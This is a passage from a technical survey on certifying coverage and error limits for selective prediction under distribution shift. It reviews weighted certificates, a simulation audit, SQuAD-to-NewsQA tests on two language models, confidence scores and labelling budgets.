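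Any PQ learner can serve as such a test. Suppose it is guaranteed to reject at most 5% of source questions and to answer at most 5% of target questions wrongly. The operator estimates the learner's rejection rate on a fresh target sample and refuses to use h if the rate is above 15%. Otherwise, h answers every question, so coverage is 100%. Even if h is wrong on every question the PQ learner would have rejected, its error rate is at most 5% + 15% = 20%, apart from sampling error.

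The 15% cutoff lets the test tolerate some shift. The rejection rate on the target is at most 5% plus the total variation distance, so the test passes whenever that distance is below 10%, apart from sampling error. A cutoff just above 5% would accept an unchanged target but might refuse after a tiny shift. Goel and colleagues (2024) develop efficient algorithms that tolerate moderate shifts, for classes such as intersections of halfspaces and for well-behaved source distributions. Liu and colleagues note that this work has no coverage floor.

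### Noisy labels

The guarantees for classification so far assume that some rule in C gives every correct label without error. Goldwasser and colleagues relax this in two ways. In the first, an adversary chooses a probability of flipping the label for each input, up to a known limit below one half. Rejectron still works, but it needs on the order of

d n² / (δ² (1 − 2η)²)

additional source examples, where η is the noise limit. With the 174,000 samples from before and noise of up to 10%, that comes to about 190 trillion, before constants and logarithms.

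The second relaxation assumes only that some rule in C has an error rate of at most η on both the source and the target. Under this assumption, no method can guarantee that the source rejection rate and the target error are both below √(η/8), however much data it uses. Rejectron comes close to this limit. At η = 2%, the limit is 5%. In the familiar–unfamiliar example, if no rule in the class does better than the classifier, η is 22% and the limit is 16.6%.

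Weighted certificates do not have this problem, because they do not require a perfect rule to exist. They also do not depend on the VC dimension, whereas the PQ formula would require about 34 billion samples of each kind to reach ε* = 7.7% for a class with a VC dimension of one million.

Noise does less harm in linear regression. Kalai and Kanade assume that the average output is a linear function of the input and measure squared error against that function, so random variation in the labels averages out. With a fixed loss of c for each abstention, the expected loss is at most c · TV(P, Q) plus a term of order log n / √n, and their algorithm runs in polynomial time.

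## Simulations in which the true error rate is known

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the source, the target and the error probability of every input, and so can calculate the true coverage and selective risk at any threshold. On real data, an operator can only compare a certificate with another estimate of the error rate. By repeating the random draw of simulated data many times, the researcher can measure how often a procedure issues false certificates, how many samples it needs, and how fast that number grows as the floor approaches the frontier. A simulation cannot show whether a real shift has the assumed form, because the researcher builds that form into the data.

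### An audit of 1,024 settings

Liu and colleagues simulated 256 combinations of parameters at each of four shift intensities, with a risk limit of 20%, δ = 0.05 and a grid of 50 thresholds. They ran most of the 1,024 settings 1,000 times each, and five of the more variable ones 2,000 to 8,000 times. A certificate counted as false if the certified threshold truly broke either limit.

The audit tested two versions of the certificate, one with known weights and one that estimates a weight for each of K cells (groups of inputs fixed before seeing the data). The second version requires an extra margin on the risk test to allow for errors in the estimates. The audit also ran four other methods on the same data.

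| Method | What it is built to guarantee | Settings with a certificate | False certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weights | Both limits | 583 | 0 |
| Estimated weights | Both limits, if weights are constant within cells | 8 | 0 |
| Worst-case weights | Both limits, for any cell weights between 1/B and B | 0 | 0 |
| Floor-free | The risk limit only | 112 | 107,157 |
| Weighted conformal | Label sets that contain the true label often enough on average | 40 | 60,469 |
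| Plug-in | Nothing | 1,024 | 190,914 |

The known-weight procedure issued at least 47 certificates in 432 of its 583 settings. In each of those 432, the 95% upper limit on the false-certificate rate was at most 6.1%. Liu and colleagues describe this as a limit on the rate over all runs, but with no false certificates in 1,000 runs that limit would be 0.3%. The 6.1% must therefore be a limit on the rate among issued certificates. The guarantee concerns all runs, so the evidence for it is stronger than the published limit suggests.

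Liu and colleagues have already proved a limit on the false-certificate rate for both the known-weight and the estimated-weight procedure, so the audit mainly checks the code and how cautious the bounds are. The bounds are very cautious. The pooled limit for known weights, 9 in a million, implies that none of about 333,000 certificates was false, although the procedure is allowed to issue a false certificate in up to 5% of runs. In a separate simulation, one of 32,000 known-weight certificates was false, at a threshold whose selective risk was almost exactly 20%.

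The absence of false certificates is less informative for estimated weights, because a procedure that almost never issues a certificate has few chances to issue a false one. In at least 575 settings, the estimated-weight procedure never issued a certificate, although the known-weight procedure found a threshold that truly met both limits.

In a follow-up with four cells and a frontier of 89.1%, Liu and colleagues gave the procedure equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled samples. It certified a floor of 69.1% in every run once it had 262,144 of each, and 77.1% once it had 1,048,576 of each. None of its 16,297 certificates was false. At the 69.1% floor, the certified thresholds had a selective risk of at most 15.0%, well below the 20% limit.

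### Why the other methods failed

Most of the other methods guarantee something different from what this audit tests, so their high failure counts do not show that they are faulty. The floor-free method, for example, certifies only risk and leaves coverage to a later check. The audit also requires coverage to meet the floor, so a certificate that is right about risk can still count as false. More than four in five of the method's certificates failed this joint test.

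Nearly all the weighted conformal certificates were false too, because a guarantee averaged over all inputs does not limit errors among the answered ones.

The plug-in method certifies whenever the estimated risk and coverage meet the limits, with no allowance for sampling error. It issued false certificates in about 18% of all runs. In 662 settings, its failure rate was significantly above the permitted 5%, even after correcting for the number of settings tested. This is the most relevant warning in the table for operators, because an operator without a certificate would naturally make the same comparison.

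The worst-case method does promise both limits, but it doesn't use the target data to narrow down the weights. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the system answers two cells, each making up 25% of the source, with error rates of 10% and 28%. The mix has not changed, so the selective risk is 19%. With B = 5, however, the method must allow for weights of 0.2 on the safer cell and 3.4 on the riskier one, which would give

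(0.2 × 10% + 3.4 × 28%) / (0.2 + 3.4) = 27%.

It therefore refuses at a 20% limit, however much data it has. With enough data, estimating the weights would rule out such an extreme change in the mix.

### The price of estimating the weights

At one operating point, where the frontier margin times the slack was 0.042, Liu and colleagues increased the labelled sample until each procedure began to certify:

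| | Known weights | Estimated weights, 4 cells |
|---|---|---|
| First certificates | 4,096 | 524,288 |
| Certificate in every run | 16,384 | 1,048,576 |

The estimated-weight procedure needed 64 times as much labelled data as the other procedure to certify every time. Estimating the weights accounts for only part of this difference, because the two procedures also divide δ and construct the coverage test differently. Liu and colleagues did not run a comparison in which only the weights differed.

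The division of δ explains little of the gap. With 50 thresholds, the known-weight simulation allows each bound a failure probability of 0.0005, while the other procedure reserves half of δ for the weights and allows each bound 0.00025. That raises log(2/δ′) from 8.3 to 9.0, which adds about 8% to the leading term in the sample size. Most of the 64-fold gap must have another cause, most likely the margin for weight errors. The gap applies to this particular estimator, which is meant to estimate all K weights accurately even though the risk test requires only one average. There is no proof that every method needs as many extra samples.

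More cells make certification much harder. The table shows how often the procedure certified at two sizes of labelled sample:

| Number of cells K | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1.05 million labelled samples | 100% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| About 4.19 million labelled samples | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Liu and colleagues also measured the sample size at which each procedure certified at least half the time, and divided the figure for estimated weights by the figure for known weights. The ratio was about 113 with four cells and grew roughly as K^0.955, with a 95% interval of 0.755 to 1.154 for the exponent. This is consistent with growth proportional to K, but the interval is wide. The table suggests slower growth, if the two sets of runs are comparable. Certifying half the time took 718,459 samples at K = 4, so proportional growth would require 5.7 million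 at K = 32, but the procedure already certified in every run at 4.19 million.

The declared bound B mattered less. Raising B had no effect while the true weights were well below it, and as the weights approached B, the required sample size grew only as B^0.62.

A better risk test does not solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues replaced the empirical-Bernstein bound with a betting test, which starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each labelled sample in turn that the threshold is safe. If the threshold is unsafe, the expected final stake is at most 1, so a very large final stake is strong evidence of safety. This version certified more often than the original in eight of the 1,024 settings and equally often in the rest, with no false certificates. However, it kept the same margin for weight errors. If that margin exceeds the error budget at a threshold, more labelled data for the risk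 test cannot make that threshold certifiable.

The betting version takes the idea of e-values from Bai and Jin, but it is not their SCoRE method, so the audit does not show how SCoRE would perform. Because SCoRE bounds an expected error rate, a simulation of it should average error rates over many batches instead of counting false certificates.

### How costs grow near the frontier

If the labelled sample needed for the risk test grows as 1/s², as the theory predicts, then on a plot with logarithmic scales it should fall along a line with slope −2 as the slack s increases. Liu and colleagues measured the slope in three families of simulated problems, using known weights:

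| Family | Slope | 95% interval | Cost of halving the slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built to satisfy the theory's margin condition | −2.002 | −2.142 to −1.862 | 4.0 times the data |
| Built from cells | −1.617 | −1.76 to −1.47 | 3.1 times |
| Not built to match the theory | −1.845 | −2.02 to −1.67 | 3.6 times |

The slope for the first family, based on nine values of the slack, fell within the range of −2.3 to −1.7 set beforehand. This mostly confirms that the asymptotic formula applies at practical sample sizes, since the family satisfies the formula's assumptions by design. The other two families are better tests of how far the pattern extends. The slope for the cell-based family is clearly shallower than −2, while the interval for the third family includes −2.

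Part of the difference comes from the error budget. The theory treats it as proportional to the slack s, but on the finite grids it grew as s^1.10, s^0.91 and s^0.99 in the three families. If the required sample depended only on the inverse square of the budget, the slopes would be −2.20, −1.82 and −1.98. These predictions put the families in the right order, but all three are too steep. The sample-size formula also contains a term that grows only as 1/s, which flattens the line when samples are small. An operator can expect the required sample to rise steeply near the frontier, but an exponent of exactly 2 is not reliable for extrapolation.

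The theory also predicts that the smallest slack a procedure can certify is the sum of a term that falls as 1/√n and a term that falls as 1/√m. To test this, Liu and colleagues fitted the sum and four alternative formulas to simulated results and measured each formula's prediction error on settings left out of the fit. With 41 settings, the sum had the smallest error (0.0154, against 0.0220 for the next best), but the confidence intervals overlapped, so the sum did not meet their preregistered criterion.

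They then applied the same criterion to a larger set of 635 settings. The sum had an error of 0.0122, with an interval of 0.0109 to 0.0134, while the nearest alternative had an error of 0.0270. The intervals did not overlap in any of the 24 random splits. This supports their explanation that the first test had too few settings, but it shows only that the sum beats four other formulas. A separate test of the exponents for n and m also failed at 41 settings, and they did not repeat it with 635.

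A formula of the right shape may still be no use for planning, because fitting it in a pilot on a mild shift can give a badly wrong estimate of how many samples certification needs under a stronger one. Liu and colleagues fitted the formula's two constants at the mildest shift intensity and used them to predict the boundary between certification and refusal at the stronger ones. The predictions kept the right order, with correlations of 0.981, 0.963 and 0.890, but their median errors were factors of 1.24, 1.91 and 3.40, far outside the preregistered 3% tolerance.

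### Which weights matter

Only answered inputs add variance to the risk test, so the second moment of the weights over those inputs, divided by squared coverage, should predict the number of labelled samples needed better than the overall effective sample size does.

In one family of 640 simulated problems, with the slack fixed at 0.05 and 100,000 unlabelled samples, the rank correlation between this measure and the number of labelled samples the estimated-weight procedure required was 0.936. For the overall effective sample size, the rank correlation was 0.026. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the measure ordered the problems exactly by the number of labelled samples required, and one near zero means that it gave no useful ordering.

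The second family gave weaker support. Within matched pairs of problems, the measure predicted the ratio of required sample sizes well, with an agreement of 0.995, but across all 640 problems the rank correlation was only 0.503. The true order is partly unknown because 162 of the problems required more samples than the largest size tested. The known-weight procedure did not show the expected pattern either. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of its sample requirements, which leaves little variation to rank. That is plausible, but it means the evidence comes mainly from one family and one procedure. The near-zero correlation for effective sample size also depends on the mix of problems in that family and could be higher elsewhere.

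### When weights vary inside a cell

The estimated-weight certificate is valid only if each cell has a single weight. In the familiar–unfamiliar example, suppose half of last year's unfamiliar questions had a 20% error rate and the other half 40%, for an average of 30%. This year, three quarters of the unfamiliar questions are the harder kind. The total number of unfamiliar questions is what the operator expected, so counting still gives a weight of 3, but the true weights are 1.5 for the easier questions and 4.5 for the harder ones.

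The error rate on unfamiliar questions is now 35%. A system that answers all the familiar questions and a random half of the unfamiliar ones has a selective risk of

(0.4 × 10% + 0.3 × 35%) / 0.7 = 20.7%.

The operator would calculate 18.6%, as before, and could issue a false certificate at the 20% limit.

Liu and colleagues simulated this kind of failure by gradually moving target inputs towards the riskier parts of each answered cell while keeping the cell totals fixed. With 4,194,304 samples, the procedure certified in every run, however far they moved the inputs. The certificates remained true for small changes, but every certificate was false once the change reached 80% of its maximum strength. By then, the true selective risk had risen from 18.4% to 20.8%, and the frontier had fallen from 77.3% to 71.5%.

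More data made the problem worse. At the maximum change, the procedure issued no false certificates with the two smaller sample sizes but did so every time with the two larger ones. With less data, the bounds were too wide for the procedure to certify the risky threshold. The known-weight procedure had no violations in the same simulated problems, which confirms that the wrong weights caused the failure.

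An operator could use smaller cells to make a constant weight within each cell more plausible, but the certification rates above show that certification quickly becomes harder as cells shrink. Because the target questions have no labels, the operator also can't tell from counting them whether the harder questions in a cell have become more common.

### Choosing the confidence bound

Other simulations test only one part of a certificate, the confidence bound on an average loss. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) compares several such bounds using samples of 100 to 10,000 losses, repeating each setting a million times. The usual normal approximation did not always achieve its stated confidence, especially when the true mean was small. Betting bounds were the tightest for losses that vary continuously between 0 and 1. For losses that are either 0 or 1, the paper recommends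 the exact binomial bound.

Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, prove that a betting interval has a smaller limiting width than existing empirical-Bernstein intervals, which gives a theoretical reason for betting's strong performance. The weighted loss w S (L − α) takes more than two values, so the binomial bound does not apply to it directly and betting is a natural choice.

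Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, compared nine families of bounds for a system that recognises what a user is asking for. Two of the four datasets, CLINC-150 and Banking77, had simulated confidence scores, and the other two used a real classifier. Half of each dataset served for calibration and the other half as a stand-in for the true distribution, with no shift between them. With a 10% risk limit and δ = 0.10, four of the methods reached the following coverage:

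| Dataset (calibration examples) | Hoeffding, δ divided | Hoeffding, fixed sequence | Exact binomial, fixed sequence | Betting, fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC-150 (11,250) | 93.2% | 94.3% | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| Banking77 (6,468) | 77.3% | 80.2% | 81.8% | 81.2% |
| MASSIVE (549) | 73.8% | 94.0% | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| NyayaBench v2 (134) | None | 3.4% | 18.5% | 18.5% |

Hoeffding's bound uses only the range of the losses. A fixed-sequence procedure tests thresholds in a set order, here starting with the strictest, and stops at the first failure, so each test can use all of δ. On MASSIVE, this reduced the allowance for sampling error from 7.9 to 4.6 percentage points. The choice of method mattered most when data were scarce.

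These coverage figures do not apply to the operator's problem, because Basu limits wrong answers as a share of all queries. At 18.5% coverage, a 10% limit of this kind would allow more than half of the answers to be wrong. To control selective risk, the operator would also have to start the fixed sequence near the coverage floor instead of at the strictest thresholds, where the system answers so few questions that the test would usually fail at once.

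Basu's results only partly support the paper's conclusion that betting gives the tightest bounds on all four datasets without data from another domain. The exact binomial bound did better than betting on MASSIVE and Banking77 at the 10% limit. At a 1% limit on MASSIVE, it reached 48.5% coverage, compared with 6.0% for betting. This is probably because Basu caps each bet at one half. With 549 examples, the capped bets can certify a 1% limit only if there are no errors, while the binomial bound allows two. A betting method with larger bets could therefore do better.

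Basu's new method starts the betting with error rates from a domain that has more data. On NyayaBench v2, it matched ordinary betting at the 10%, 15% and 20% limits. At the 5% limit, it raised coverage from 5.5% to 6.9%, a difference of two queries in a test set of 146. It also requires labelled examples from the target, which the operator does not have.

Across 162 combinations of method, risk limit and δ on each dataset, Basu found no violations with real scores, but seven on CLINC-150 and two on Banking77 with simulated scores. All nine involved the binomial or betting bounds, and none exceeded the limit by more than 0.8 percentage points. Basu attributes them to the simulated scores, but these bounds do not require accurate scores and can fail with probability up to δ, which ranged from 5% to 20%. The measured error on the test half also varies by chance. All the combinations for a dataset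 used the same random split, so neither the nine violations nor the lack of violations with real scores is good evidence of how often the bounds fail.

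## Tests on real shifted data

On real data, nobody knows the true weights, and measuring the error rate on the target requires labelling some of it. To test a certificate, researchers withhold these labels until the procedure has certified or refused, then use them to check its decision. To test a selection score, they use the labels to measure the error rate at every threshold, which shows how much coverage the score could have reached at a given error rate. Tests of scores are far more common, but they provide no guarantee, because an operator would not have the labels needed to find the right threshold.

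### The question-answering audit

Liu and colleagues tested their estimated-weight certificate on one real shift. The labelled source was SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia passages, and the target was NewsQA, which has questions about news articles. Before describing any data, they set a risk limit of 10%, a coverage floor of 60% and δ = 0.05. They counted an answer as correct if its F1 score, which measures its word overlap with a reference answer, was at least 0.5.

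The procedure was run 1,000 times on each of two language models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the same 4,212 evaluation questions. Llama replaced a model that was unavailable, and DeepSeek was added under a preregistered rule for moving to a stronger model. The DeepSeek test is not counted as independent confirmation of the Llama test.

The certificate refused in all 2,000 runs, each time because of the risk test. Liu and colleagues then used the target labels to estimate the frontier:

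| Model | Risk limit | Estimated frontier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10% | 5.0% | 3.5% to 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10% | 20.9% | 16.0% to 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20% | 52.5% | 46.4% to 59.7% |

At the 10% limit, both frontiers are far below the 60% floor, so refusing was the right decision for these two models on this shift. DeepSeek also falls short at a 20% limit, but only narrowly. The upper end of its interval is just under 60%, and the intervals are not adjusted for testing several limits or for choosing the threshold on the same data. At the 10% limit, the stronger model's frontier is four times the weaker model's, so an even stronger model might reach the floor. The audit contains no example of a certificate issued on real data.

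### Too little data to certify anything

A correct refusal on SQuAD is weak evidence that the procedure works, because it would have refused anyway with so few labelled samples. The main configuration had 16 cells and a weight bound of B = 10. In the simulations, the procedure never certified with 16 cells and about 1.05 million labelled samples, and SQuAD has only a little over 100,000 questions.

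The margin that the risk test reserves for errors in the weights gives another check. By the formula in the preprint, this margin is at least

2B √(2 log(4 × 65 / 0.025) / n_w)

for 64 thresholds, where n_w is the number of labelled questions used to estimate the weights. With 50,000 questions, it comes to 0.385. A system that answered every question correctly would have an error budget of only 0.10, so the procedure would refuse even that system. The code that Liu and colleagues ran uses a different formula, which appears to give a smaller margin, so this is only a rough guide.

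They also repeated the DeepSeek test in 11 configurations, covering 8, 16 or 32 cells, weight bounds of 5, 10 or 20, and two small adjustments to the main setting. In every configuration, 15 of the 64 thresholds passed the coverage test and none passed the risk test. So the refusal did not depend on these choices, but a shortage of data could have produced the same pattern.

### How the plug-in method failed

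The plug-in method, which makes no allowance for sampling error, certified Llama, the weaker model, in 99.9% of runs. Essentially all of these certificates were false, with a true selective risk of 27.8%. The method certified DeepSeek, the stronger model, in only one of 1,000 runs, and that certificate was also false, with a risk of 21.9% at 61.4% coverage.

A likely explanation for the Llama result is that the weights did not capture how NewsQA differs from SQuAD. Sampling error alone is an unlikely cause, because the method certified in nearly every run and so must have consistently estimated a risk below 10% when the true risk was almost three times as high.

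If both methods used the same cell weights, more SQuAD labels would eventually have led the formal certificate to approve Llama, just as more data led to false certificates in the simulations where weights varied inside a cell. The shortage of data may therefore have prevented a false certificate.

### How a better score enlarges coverage

DeepSeek's estimated frontier depends on its confidence score as well as its answers. In the one run that the plug-in method certified, the model answered 61.4% of questions and got 78.1% of those right, so it answered about 48% of all questions correctly. A score that ranked every correct answer ahead of every wrong one could reach at least 48 / 0.9 = 53% coverage at the 10% limit, compared with the estimated 20.9%. That score could reach the 60% floor if the model would also have been right on about 16% of the questions it left unanswered. No real score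 ranks answers perfectly, but the comparison suggests that a better score could add a lot of coverage without changing the model's answers.

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, measured a gain of this kind. They trained a second model, called a calibrator, to predict whether the answers of a question-answering model trained on SQuAD were right. They trained the calibrator on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from another dataset, and used 800 more for tuning. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from a dataset not used to train or tune the calibrator. They used five shifted datasets, including NewsQA.

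At 80% accuracy, the system answered 56% of questions with the calibrator and 48% with the model's own probabilities. The calibrator's better ranking raised correct answers from 38.4% to 44.8% of all questions and wrong answers from 9.6% to 11.2%. These increases of 6.4 and 1.6 points are in the four-to-one ratio that a 20% risk limit allows.

Even so, 56% is below a 60% floor. The result is also not directly comparable with the later audit, because half of the test questions came from the source and Kamath and colleagues counted only exact matches to a reference as correct.

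### Likelihood-ratio scores

Heng and Soh, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, derive scores from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Let p_c(x) be how common an input x is among those the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) how common it is among those it gets wrong. The lemma implies that the best score is the ratio p_c(x) / p_w(x), or anything that ranks inputs in the same order. By Bayes' rule,

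p_c(x) / p_w(x) = [(1 − η(x)) / η(x)] × [R / (1 − R)],

where η(x) is the error probability at x and R is the overall error rate. The second factor is the same for every input, so the ratio ranks inputs from safest to riskiest, as the optimal rule for a known target does.

In the formula, covariate shift changes only R and leaves η(x) the same, so if the score is perfect, a ratio learned from the source still ranks target inputs correctly. The operator could keep that score and would only need a new threshold.

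In practice the ratio is unknown, so Heng and Soh estimate it from the features that a trained network computes for each image. They divide the labelled training images into those the network classified correctly and those it got wrong. Their Δ-KNN score is the average log-distance from a new image to its nearest neighbours in the wrong group, minus the same average for the correct group. If the neighbours in the wrong group are all at distance 4 and those in the correct group are all at distance 2, the score is log(4/2) = 0.69. Swapping the distances gives −0.69, which marks the image as risky. Δ-MDS instead treats each group as Gaussian and compares the distances to the class averages, adjusted for how the features vary. Both scores work best when added to RLog, an earlier score equal to the gap between the network's two highest raw outputs.

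They tested the scores on ImageNet and six shifted versions of it, including sketches, artistic renditions, newly collected photographs and digitally corrupted images. Each shifted test set also contained ordinary ImageNet images. One classifier, CLIP, matches images to text descriptions, while the other, EVA, was a conventional classifier with labelled training images. The table shows selective risk averaged over all coverage levels, so lower is better:

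| Score | CLIP, seven test sets | EVA, four test sets | Amazon reviews, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax output | 8.4% | 5.4% | 13.9% |
| RLog | 5.7% | 4.1% | 14.1% |
| Δ-KNN plus RLog | 5.0% | 4.0% | 13.8% |
| Δ-MDS plus RLog | 5.1% | 3.9% | 13.9% |

Much of the improvement on images comes from RLog, which needs no extra labelled examples. The new scores add a smaller gain. On Amazon reviews, the only text dataset, the new scores make almost no difference, and the best combination, Δ-MDS plus the softmax score, reaches 13.6%. An operator of a question-answering system so has little reason to expect gains as large as those on images.

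Heng and Soh recommend EVA over CLIP because EVA's average risk is 3.86% and CLIP's is 5.01%. The EVA average covers four test sets, while the CLIP average covers all seven, including three that are easier to compare on a subset of classes. On the same four sets, CLIP's average is 6.43%, so the case for EVA is stronger than they state.

On ordinary ImageNet, the method does not need many labels. With 0.1% of the labelled images, or about one per class, Δ-KNN plus RLog had an average risk of 4.81%, compared with 4.83% for RLog alone. With all the labels, its average risk fell to 3.98%. These results do not show how many labels the score needs under shift. Because they are averaged over all coverage levels, they also do not show how many inputs a system could answer at a 20% risk limit.

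### When confidence no longer separates errors

Other recent benchmarks show that an ordinary confidence score can rank inputs badly after a shift. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) measures the gap between a classifier's accuracy at each coverage level and the accuracy a perfect ranking would give. Its tests include Camelyon17-WILDS, a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital. The gap widened as shifts became stronger.

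Recalibrating the probabilities does not necessarily improve selection. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant, made the stated confidence more accurate but did not eliminate the gap. With two classes, it cannot change how inputs rank by confidence, so at any coverage the system answers the same inputs as before. Deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, improved selection because they changed the ranking.

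*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite and aerial images. Abstaining on the least confident 10% of inputs helped less as shifts became more severe. For the most overconfident models, it eventually lowered accuracy on the answered inputs, because these models were right more often on the inputs they discarded than on those they answered.

Confident errors on strongly shifted inputs made up 9.9% of test samples on average. If a system answered 60% of inputs and made all of these errors, they alone would give a selective risk of 9.9 / 60 = 16.5%. This exceeds a 10% limit, however well the score ranks the other inputs.

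A score that ranks answers well can still fail with a fixed threshold. If a shift raised every confidence value by 0.1, the order and the attainable frontier would stay the same, but a threshold of 0.8 would let through answers that used to score 0.7. *SIEVES* (2026), a study of question answering about images, therefore tests the ranking and the threshold separately. SIEVES is a small model that scores the answers of a larger one. Weighting a vote among five sampled answers by its scores, instead of counting each answer equally, improved all three measures of selection in six of seven settings. Those measures test only the ranking. In a stricter test, the researchers choose a threshold on 3,695 held-out answers and apply it unchanged to five other datasets. They use no target labels, so the test matches the task of an operator who has none.

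### Shifts that change the error rates

The covariate-shift assumption can fail when annotators of two datasets mark answer phrases of different lengths, even if the question, passage and model's answer are identical. Suppose a model answers "Friday". If the reference answer is "on Friday morning", the F1 score is 0.5 and the model's answer counts as correct. If the reference is "early on Friday morning", F1 is 0.4 and it counts as wrong. The model's error rate on the same inputs can therefore differ between the two datasets.

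The weights are also a problem, because a news article in NewsQA is unlikely to occur word for word in SQuAD, so the density ratio for whole texts is unbounded. Grouping questions into a few cells makes the weights finite, but the certificate then relies on each cell having the same average error rate for Wikipedia passages and news articles. If the cells depend on the model's confidence, this condition fails when the model is more often confidently wrong about news.

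*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) studies a shift that removes evidence, giving Google's Gemini model a third as many frames from each video. The model's confidence changed only modestly. Its error rate at a given confidence on full videos would therefore be an unreliable guide to its error rate at the same confidence with fewer frames.

Weighting has also fallen short for a related kind of guarantee. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) evaluates sets of possible labels that should contain the true label often enough in every class, using action recognition and images in different styles. Weighted conformal prediction improved many classes, and separate source thresholds for each class helped the worst ones, but neither kept every class near the target rate. These methods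 do not abstain, so the result is not direct evidence about selective risk, but it shows that source labels may not be enough under real shifts.

### Buying a few target labels

*ASPEST* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) uses a small labelling budget for target inputs to improve both the classifier and its confidence score. It fine-tunes several copies of the source model on the labelled target inputs and averages their predictions from different stages of training. It then trains the copies further, using some of these averaged predictions as labels. In each round, it selects inputs to label according to how uncertain the averaged predictions are.

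One test took a model trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and applied it to photographs of house numbers (SVHN). With 100 target labels, ASPEST raised the accuracy averaged over all coverage levels from 79.36% to 88.84%. The evaluation excludes the labelled inputs, so this accuracy covers only the answers the system gives without human help.

Labels chosen this way cannot directly certify the result, because they overrepresent difficult inputs. The operator would need a separate random sample from the target. If the system answers 60% of questions at a fixed threshold and 15% of its answers are wrong, about 200 labelled answers give a roughly even chance of certifying a 20% error limit with 95% confidence. That requires labelling about 330 random questions, or fewer if the operator labels only those the system answers. With 50 candidate thresholds, about 650 labelled answers are needed.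 The operator can still use unlabelled questions to estimate coverage.

Such a sample requires no weights and no covariate-shift assumption, since the labels come from the distribution on which the system will operate. It also needs far fewer labels than the hundreds of thousands that the estimated-weight certificate required in simulations. But the certificate no longer applies once the target distribution changes again. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) addresses repeated shifts for language models that choose among fixed options. A new batch of labels may arrive after each change, and the method is designed to keep selective risk below a limit with high probability while answering as many inputs as possible, without guaranteeing a minimum coverage.
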